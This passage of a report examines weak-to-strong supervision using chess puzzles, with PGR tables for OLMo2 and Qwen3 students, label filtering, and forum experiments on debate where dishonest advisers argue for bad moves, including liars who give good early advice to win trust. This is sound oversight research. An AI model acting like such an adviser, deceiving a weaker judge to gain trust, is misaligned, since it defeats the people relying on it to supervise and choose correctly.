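In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) repeated the chess experiment with openly available models and a better way of choosing labels. They trained a small network to predict, from a supervisor's internal activations as it finishes an answer, whether that answer is right. Each student then trained on the 50,000 puzzles whose labels the network rated most likely to be right. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved and the PGR calculated from those scores.

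| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, filtered labels | Student, true answers | PGR, unfiltered | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B to 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 35% | 52% |
| OLMo2, 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 89% | 103% |
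| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 95% | 113% |

The paper reports higher figures for the OLMo2 models, which it calls "recovery", because it measures progress from zero rather than from the supervisor's score. In the first row, for example, it reports 70% instead of 35%.

PGR no longer falls steadily as the student grows, but these students are at most 23 times the size of their supervisors, a far narrower range than OpenAI tested.

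The unfiltered Qwen3 results are the strangest. The supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so most of its labels were probably wrong, yet the largest student scored within two points of the one trained on true answers. The wrong labels may have varied enough to largely cancel out, as weak players' mistakes did when Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games for *Transcendence*. Alternatively, the students may have mainly learned from the labels how to write a move. Before training, the models scored close to zero and often failed to produce a valid move, so they could learn something useful even from a wrong label. Training a student on random legal moves would help to distinguish between these explanations.

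PGR can exceed 100% because the "ceiling" is only the score after training on true answers to 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the true answers, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. The filter therefore helped mostly by choosing better puzzles to learn from. It favoured easy puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain the gain, because randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of ratings and unfiltered labels gave the largest student only 35.9%.

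Training through intermediate models helped again, though on its own it raised the largest student's score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. Adding filtering at each step brought the score to 48.2%.

The researchers also used Stockfish to examine trusted moves that the answer key marked wrong. About two thirds led to a winning mate, and many scored higher than the keyed move. They conclude that the key is often suboptimal. In many cases, it is more likely that the position has several mates and the key lists only one, a known weakness of exact-match grading. Either way, the key overstates the supervisor's error rate.

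### Choosing between advisers

A weak judge might also do better by listening to stronger players argue. In *debate*, two advisers argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, where the judge hears only one adviser, who may be wrong or dishonest.

The chess tests of this idea are informal and very small. In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis posted two positions on a forum and wrote the arguments of an honest and a dishonest adviser for each. In the first position, Black could move the queen to c5 or trade queens. Three of the five readers who stated a preference chose the trade, the weaker move. One of the three, who had a US Chess Federation rating of 2100, called the honest adviser's case against the trade "total nonsense". One of the two who preferred c5 did so mainly because it looked like a move an engine would find.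 Willis later acknowledged that both moves were playable, which makes this position a poor test.

In the second position, readers could question the advisers. One reader questioned them at length but never asked about the pawn capture that refutes `h2h4`, and chose that move, the dishonest adviser's, with 75% confidence. An engine evaluated the position as two pawns in Black's favor after `h2h4` and two pawns in White's favor after the honest adviser's `h2h3`. On the Lichess curve, the mistake cuts White's expected score from 68% to 32%.

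Forum members also played two full games in which a weaker player received advice from one honest and two dishonest advisers. In the first, a player rated very roughly 850 beat a computer opponent rated at an estimated 1200 to 1300. The player never worked out who was honest, and gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being honest. The liars had suggested mostly good moves early on to gain trust, and the computer made several simple mistakes. In the second game, a beginner lost after following a liar's advice to capture a rook, which let White take the black queen. The honest adviser had objected strongly, but time was running out. The beginner had also mistakenly thought there was only one liar.

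Two games and a handful of readers are too few to show whether debate works. A better experiment would use separate positions, have an engine score every choice, and compare judges who decide alone, with one adviser, and with two. If debate raises the share of right choices from 60% to 70%, an experiment with about 350 positions per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

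The experimenter should also let the judge play on after taking the advice, because the engine's best move isn't always the most useful recommendation. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested this in simulations and with human players. When advice was rare, suggestions based on how the player would continue worked better than the engine's best moves, especially for players of low and medium skill. The advantage shrank as advice became more frequent.

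Better evidence about debate comes from other subjects with checkable answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested language models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, as when Gemini 3 Flash judged arguments by Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially bad if the adviser has to defend an answer it wouldn't choose. A chess experiment would have the same problem if its only adviser were told to argue for a blunder.

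### How far the analogy goes

The chess results may overstate how well supervision by people would work. A student can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy, and in OpenAI's chess experiment larger students agreed with their supervisors less often. But a model trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case on language tasks by putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which made copying trivial. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to almost zero. A chess version of this test could use a supervisor with a simple, consistent fault, such as always capturing the most valuable piece available.

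The result also depends on what the student already knows. OpenAI's models had seen many games by good players, so a weak supervisor may only have needed to bring out knowledge they already had. People might find it harder to bring out abilities that a superhuman model developed without human examples. Other models may have little chess skill at all. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that base models fell to random-level play in positions unlike those they had probably seen in training. If a student fails in such positions, it may lack the knowledge rather than good supervision.

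Puzzles also have one right answer, while a business plan or an essay can be good in many ways. Ordinary chess positions, which often have several good moves, would be a closer comparison. The experimenter could calculate PGR from the average expected score of the chosen moves, but this would rely on an engine's estimates.

Many real tasks never get an answer key, and this difference from chess is the hardest to remove. Researchers use the key to develop their methods as well as to grade them. On OpenAI's language tasks, choosing when to stop training by checking the true answers gave a PGR about 10 points higher than choosing by the supervisor's labels. The network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to filter labels also learned from true answers. On chess puzzles with the Qwen3 supervisor, it scored a right label above a wrong one about 91% of the time. When the researchers trained it on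 chess and applied it to multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, that figure fell to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
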